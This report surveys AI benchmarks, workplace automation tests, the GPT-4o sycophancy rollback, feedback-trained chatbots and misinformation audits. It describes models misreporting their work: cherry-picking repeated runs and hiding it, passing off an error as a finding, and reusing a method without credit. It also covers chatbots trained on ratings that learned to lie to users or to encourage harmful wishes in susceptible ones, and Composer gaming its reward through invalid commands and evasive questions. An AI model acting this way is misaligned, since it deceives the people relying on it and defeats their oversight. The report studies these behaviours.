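| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts |
| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, emails |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Success | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Better than or equal to the professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
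| Best later score | 15.8% (July 2026) | Not available |

The 74% is GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and rated it equal in 14%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the best current system would probably score higher.

The two benchmarks define success in nearly the same way, so their definitions cannot account for the gap in scores. The choice of model cannot account for it either, because GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval with a high reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

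The evidence suggests that the length of the work is not the explanation. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks. Experts take only about two hours on average to do these tasks, yet the best score in February was 30%. Agents in that benchmark have to find what they need among irrelevant files and half-finished projects, whereas GDPval supplies only the necessary material.

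The kind of output matters more. The freelance projects had to produce something evaluators could see or hear, so the selection favoured multimedia work, and current models are weaker with images than with text. Models showed the same weakness on Google's easy questions. The agents also lacked some standard design programs, such as Photoshop, because these do not run on the test's operating system.

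Neither score measures the share of jobs AI could take over. Every task in both tests starts with a complete brief and ends with a single delivery, whereas employees ask questions, receive feedback and know how their company works. GDPval's experts may also have preferred a polished document without checking it as closely as a paying customer would. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued, with GDPval as its main example, that even carefully made benchmarks are a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

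### Epoch AI's test on its own work

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI's staff did not find this true of their own work. In Hong's November test, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard for an employee.

Models fell short in an earlier round, published in October. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff listed requirements for each task, and Epoch AI would hand a task over only if a model met all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

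Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and that an editor would have rejected or sent back every task, so the 65% does not mean that the models could do two-thirds of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Catching the mistake required someone who knew how to run the experiment.

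The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where a staff designer had made a simple one.

The method is also biased against the models. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task that AI learns to do, the average score can stay low even as AI does more of the work. The sample is also very small, and the people who set the standard were judging a tool that might replace them.

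### Inventing a training method

Another Epoch AI test covers work that AI companies particularly want to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a better way to train a language model and compared the results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early to know about SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access.

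GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. This figure compares results after similar amounts of time. A more generous figure is 35%, but it does not account for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. Scores vary by chance from one training run to the next, and each model repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method has an even chance of beating the baseline in any one run, the best of five runs will beat it 97% of the time. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

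The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, the researchers had to check everything, which made the help less valuable.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent new methods. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and did not mention where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented a different change as its contribution, though that change helped little. Neither model fully matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known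 idea as well as thinking of a new one.

A comparison with one method, SDPO, is weak support for a general conclusion. The comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success. Many human researchers with the same resources would also have failed to invent something as good, and the test had no group of people working under the same conditions.

### From a faster task to a small gain in a job

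Checking can use up most of what a chatbot saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand, and requesting and checking a chatbot's draft takes 15 minutes. If the draft is good, the work is done. If it is bad, the worker throws it away and writes the report by hand. With *p* as the share of good drafts, the average time per report is

15 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes.

The chatbot saves time only if more than 25% of its drafts are good. At 15.8%, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index, each report would take about 66 minutes, longer than without AI. At GDPval's rate of 74%, each would take about 31 minutes. If checking took 30 minutes instead of 15, a report would take 46 minutes at the 74% rate, and the chatbot would save half as much time.

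Real workers can improve these numbers by repairing bad drafts, as they often do, but they also worsen them by missing some errors. A worker could check only the bad drafts if the agent reliably identified them, but the agents in the Princeton study were poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

The share of the job that the chatbot affects also limits how much time it can save. Suppose the reports take up ten hours of a 40-hour week. At 31 minutes each, they would take about five hours, so halving the time spent on reports would save 12% of the week. Even a perfect chatbot that needed no checking could not save more than 25% without taking over other parts of the job.

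New tasks reduce the gain further. If the worker now spends two hours a week reviewing colleagues' AI drafts, the saving drops from about five hours to three, or 7% of the week. Brand and Burnham expect that as AI improves, people will keep shifting their time from carrying out tasks to planning, delegating and checking.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 Danish occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers, including software developers, teachers and journalists, to official records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after the technology arrived.

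Users in the Danish surveys reported saving about 3% of their working time. Some workers had also gained new tasks. Teachers, for example, now had to check whether ChatGPT had written their students' homework.

Chatbots could have made the Danish workers faster without changing their pay or recorded hours. The employer may keep the benefit, or the worker may take it as an easier day, and a contract may fix the recorded hours. The study's surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents that can work for hours on their own were common, so it cannot rule out larger effects in 2026.

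One estimate for 2026 covers a single company, Anthropic, where AI can help with a much larger share of the work. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's role in the research.

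Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said only that it might soon reach that point. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

This is compatible with the poor results in Epoch AI's invention test, because a model in that test had to do everything from the first idea to the final write-up, while Anthropic's researchers can choose the direction, give AI the parts it does well and discard its bad results. But the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial, because there is no comparable group that worked without AI over the same months. It also measures the pace of progress by scores on a capability index, and the models at the top of that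 index failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

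## Learning from users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can make its users faster without getting better itself. Whether it improves depends on what its developer does with records of its use. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings, and it flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Cursor, which makes the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial, reports that training on its users' choices improved its models.

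### How use can reach the model

Because chatting leaves a model's weights unchanged, correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not by itself improve its answers to the next person. Use can still affect the product in four ways:

- Developers use ratings and conversations as training material for a later version.
- In live comparisons, often called A/B tests, developers give a new version to some users and decide from their ratings and habits whether to release it to everyone.
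- The product stores notes about a person and adds them to that person's later conversations, which changes the answers but not the model.
- Subscriptions and fees help pay for the next model.

Only the first two let users' reactions shape the model, and both work slowly at most companies. Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other developers train on fixed datasets or the work of paid raters, and release a new model only every few months.

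### What OpenAI changed and how it missed the problem

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times since May 2024. In the last stage of training for an update, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

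The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

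Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results and the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

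The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and what it saw led it to change ChatGPT's system instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let users try some versions early, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle.

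Almost everything known about the causes comes from these two accounts. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data. The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How approval can outweigh accuracy

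Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the plan has a serious flaw. During training, the model writes two answers. The frank one explains the flaw and scores 0.9 for accuracy but only 0.5 for approval, because some users dislike hearing it. The flattering one praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing, which earns 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If *w* is the weight on approval and 1 − *w* the weight on accuracy, the total rewards are:

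- frank answer: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.43. At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.82 to 0.66. Suppose a developer then makes three changes, each of which adds 0.1 to the weight on approval. After two changes, the frank answer still leads by 0.74 to 0.72. After the third, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.70, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed a problem, which fits OpenAI's account of changes that looked good separately.

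On most questions people prefer the accurate answer, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Giving approval extra weight in training does little harm on these questions, so a test made up of them will not reveal the problem. A live comparison that relies on ratings won't reveal it either, because it measures the same approval that the training has just increased.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on user feedback could teach a chatbot to deceive users. The researchers trained open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error,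 so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another setting, modelled on therapy, the team set only 2% of users to reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these susceptible users from their background descriptions, and encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. A live comparison would have been more misleading, because the susceptible users' good ratings would have raised the chatbot's average.

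Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent real users in general, and the largest model they trained had only 27 billion parameters. Their results show what this kind of training can produce but do not measure how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

### A dispute over the cause

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training that rewards the answers people prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. These models learned first to continue text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models' scores after the imitation stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy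 in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

In one of the larger increases late in training, the rate at which a model called OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions unexpectedly rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

This is good evidence that developers cannot remove sycophancy just by fixing the preference stage. But it doesn't rule out the thumbs-up data as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and they learned from prepared preference datasets rather than ratings from a product's own users. GPT-4o's earliest training alone also can't explain why it changed abruptly from one update to the next.

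### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models' replies with people's judgements. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The study's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points. The figures for the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47) average about 49, and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. On ordinary advice questions, people affirmed 39% of actions, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

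The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly twice as large or more when participants only imagined being in a dispute. Neither a neutral, machine-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effects.

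In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trains on user ratings therefore has a reason to keep sycophancy, even though it can harm users.

These experiments measured what people intended just after a chat, not what they later did. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so those who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. Since both groups used a chatbot, the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

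In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. One group then decided without a chatbot, while the others talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot supported the user's initial leaning in 62% of its arguments. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the reverse. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. This is probably because even a slanted conversation contained facts and objections that people had not considered. The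 more sycophantic version removed most of the convergence but did not drive people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Both studies found that additional sycophancy leaves people more attached to their original view. Their results seem to conflict on whether people want it, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. But Cheng and colleagues compared a typical commercial level of sycophancy with a lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a higher one. People may like about as much sycophancy as they already get. That would help explain why OpenAI could withdraw its update without losing what users valued in ChatGPT, though the company has published nothing that would test this.

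### Gains from accepted edits

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

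0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company collects reactions to each new version for up to two hours before the next round of training.

Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model improved at choosing when to make a suggestion. This helps programmers who are trying to concentrate, but it is a gain in reliability more than in the range of things the model can do.

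Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor, which sells the product, gives no margins of error and doesn't make clear whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

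The same report describes two ways Composer exploited its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing a steep fall in edits. Composer's questions were partly a way to avoid a bad score, although asking questions can make a chatbot more useful, as the medical studies showed.

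### Learning from conversations

Chatbot users seldom press a key to accept or reject an answer, but many react to it in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) examined WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users tried again with some feedback, and in only 1% they gave praise. The team, mostly from Meta, had a small Llama model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, then trained it to prefer the new versions. The trained model followed instructions better and matched individual users' preferences more closely. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests also rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but for that part the team had to simulate users who pointed out errors in mathematics.

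Others have had less success. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was a particularly poor guide. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for doing something it should have refused to do. *WildReward* (2026) found that users also complained about correct refusals, and it classed 82% of follow-up messages as containing no explicit feedback.

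Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such studies underrate feedback because AI judges fail to recognise the improvements it produces. They asked two models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

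This supports the idea that users have information the model lacks. However, another AI judge decided which problems counted as fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human annotators' verdicts. The experiment also revised single answers without training a model on them, so it doesn't show that later users would benefit.

### What makes feedback informative

A user's rating is useful to the extent that it depends on the quality of the answer. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but a patient may have no way to check a diagnosis. One participant in the Oxford trial relied on how confident the chatbot seemed, so a thumbs-up from that person would have rewarded the chatbot for sounding confident.

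| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the answer | Flattery and improper help also earn it |
| Complaint in the next message | What the user thinks is wrong | The user may be mistaken or may object to a correct refusal |
| Accepted suggestion | The edit looked right at the time | The error may appear later |
| Edit that stays in the code | The user still found it good enough later | A model can protect its score by avoiding hard edits |
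| Code that passes its tests | The program does what the tests check | Tests can miss faults, and a model can exploit the gaps |

Some of the best feedback for coding comes from tests, which are unaffected by tone and don't require users. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used the program's existing tests to check the result. But Cursor found that the model exploited weaknesses in these tasks as it became more capable.

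Models also learn much more from detailed feedback, such as "step 3 is wrong", than from "wrong" alone. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on step-by-step criticism of its reasoning, and it scored 16 percentage points higher than one that had received only a right-or-wrong reward. The criticism came from an AI critic, but users sometimes provide something similar. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, gets a long answer and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The paper's training method compares how likely the model is to produce each piece of its answer with and without the complaint in its input. Pieces that the complaint makes less likely are probably the ones at fault, so the training can correct them and leave the rest alone.

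### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy persisted across the industry after OpenAI promised to test for it. Conlon and Schwardmann put the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy in either direction since 2024, despite wider use and better models.

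*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found much the same within one model family. On 350 prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the much newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42. The generation between them did clearly worse.

Despite those low scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three most sycophantic of ten models in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which used real conflicts at work and in private life. Its average score was above 4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell in between. Many of the models sided with the user more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. A model can reject a false or harmful claim and still tell someone that they handled an argument with their sister perfectly, so its score on one kind of test is weak evidence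 of how it will do on the other.

Some tests also count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply says that the earth is round and acknowledges the humiliation. Their benchmark scores the correction and the acknowledgment separately. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages and keeps pressing for agreement. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under this pressure, but the models became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. The 500 scenarios exaggerate how often models would fail in ordinary use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one.

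## Answering or declining: whether chatbots have become more assertive

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false claims in the news in August 2024, and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that were correct rose from 51% to 65%. The drop in refusals is clear, but each round of the audit uses only ten false claims, so it is much harder to tell whether the chatbots also became less truthful.

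### How NewsGuard runs its audits

In each round of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard picks ten claims from its catalogue of falsehoods spreading online about politics, health, international affairs and companies. It gives each chatbot three prompts per claim, 30 in total. The first asks about the claim neutrally, the second assumes it is true and asks for details, and the third is written as if by a "malign actor" who wants to produce misinformation and may try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts class each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation.

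The table combines five rounds. The last column leaves out the replies that declined to answer.

| Round | Repeated the falsehood | Declined | Debunked | Falsehoods among actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

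The doubling in the rate of falsehoods depends on which months are compared, while the fall in refusals is much steadier. From August to August, the rate of falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%, but from July to July it fell from 30% (NewsGuard, 2024, the first audit) to 20%. The claims change every month, and some are harder to check than others. In *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard suggested that July's low rate might reflect a month with less breaking news. All ten chatbots are also tested on the same ten claims, so a single claim that most of them get wrong can move the average by several points.

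Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reported that Claude had the lowest error rate in August 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at 16.67%. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude gave three wrong answers and Gemini gave five.

The rate has stayed in the same range since then. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT running on GPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran another round in May but left the overall rate out of its public summary.

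These figures don't measure error rates on ordinary news questions, because every prompt concerns a known falsehood and a third are written from the viewpoint of someone trying to produce propaganda. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the propaganda prompts on the grounds that some real users do have an agenda. That is a fair reason to test them, but the average combines two different failures, helping a propagandist and misleading a curious reader. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it licenses its data to AI companies to help them reduce misinformation.

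### The part played by web search

NewsGuard attributes the change mainly to search. A chatbot without web access could say that an event was too recent for its training data. With access, it answers from the pages it finds, which may include few corrections at first. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts, and that both changes made them more useful and accurate in some cases. Between the two August audits, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 and falsehoods by 17.

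Search cannot be the whole explanation, because Perplexity was built around web search from the start. It debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later. Harder claims, a change in the product or worse search results could each explain the decline.

A special NewsGuard audit in March 2025 drew the most detailed criticism. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the narratives in 33.55% of responses and declined to answer in 18.22% (infoDOCKET, 2025). NewsGuard warned that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed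 to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, almost always after very specific questions on subjects that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and consider the lack of better sources a better explanation than deliberate grooming for why chatbots repeat falsehoods.

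However, the 5% does not refute NewsGuard's figure. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and the test took place weeks after NewsGuard published it. NewsGuard points out that repeating its audits often gives different results because rebuttals have appeared and companies have updated their products.

NPR's July 2026 test with NewsGuard left out the malign prompts. Six chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. NPR wrote in its headline that they did "surprisingly well", although NewsGuard had presented a similar failure rate as a problem in January. NPR had compared the chatbots with search engines. It was less common for a chatbot to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged than for a search engine to return a first page of results on which every relevant link repeated it. Google objected that such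 queries are "rare" and do not represent normal use.

Some of the muddled answers expressed doubt, but too late to be of much use. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI wrongly presented the claim as a French magazine's reporting. It didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, but a study that only counted hedges would have classed the answer as cautious.

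### Two earlier signs of the trend

Researchers had noticed the decline in refusals before NewsGuard's second August audit. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. The questions ranged from addition and anagrams to geography and science. Larger models, and models refined to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, and when they failed to answer correctly, they were more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid the question. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones.

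The newest model in that study was GPT-4, and some later models have reversed the pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, though it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

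The other early finding concerns medical disclaimers, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released over several years on the same health questions and medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

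A standard disclaimer reminds people to see a doctor but doesn't identify which answers are doubtful. Replies can instead express more specific caution. In the 2026 follow-up to the ChatGPT Health test, many free-text replies made their advice conditional on facts the model did not have or asked the patient a question. Such a reply may be more careful than one with a disclaimer, even if it contains none. The two studies measured different things, so they cannot show whether medical answers have become more or less cautious overall.

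### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, first set out their two-part explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). One part covers the first stage of training, and the other covers how developers test the finished model.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training, learning to continue text, produces false statements even if every training document is true. Their main example is birthdays, which cannot be inferred from other facts about a person. A model that has not learned someone's birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

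Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a very large training set concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how much is missing. If a fifth of a sample consists of things seen exactly once, the chance that the next item will be something entirely new is also about a fifth. A model that imitates its data faithfully will therefore state birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those will be wrong. This gives a lower limit:

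hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − corrections

The corrections cover lucky guesses, sample size and any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data. The sample-size correction is about 12 percentage points with a million statements and half a point with a billion. The model may well have learned some of the facts that appear once, but the number of these facts matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the data.

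This limit applies to a model straight after the first stage of training. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", so hallucinations are not inevitable, as OpenAI stresses in its summary of the paper. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining is better.

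If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

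The same calculation shows why NewsGuard's two August audits are hard to rank. If a debunk earns one point, a refusal earns zero and a falsehood loses one, the chatbots scored 33 points per 100 questions in 2024 and 30 in 2025. Between the two audits, the score rose from 51 to 65 if falsehoods carry no penalty, but fell from −3 to −40 if each loses three points. NewsGuard's wider failure rate counts refusals and falsehoods equally, and by that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% failures to 35%.

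Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine, each still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, because the models had instructions on when to abstain.

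The team also tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, the remedy improved every model's score.

### Objections to the argument

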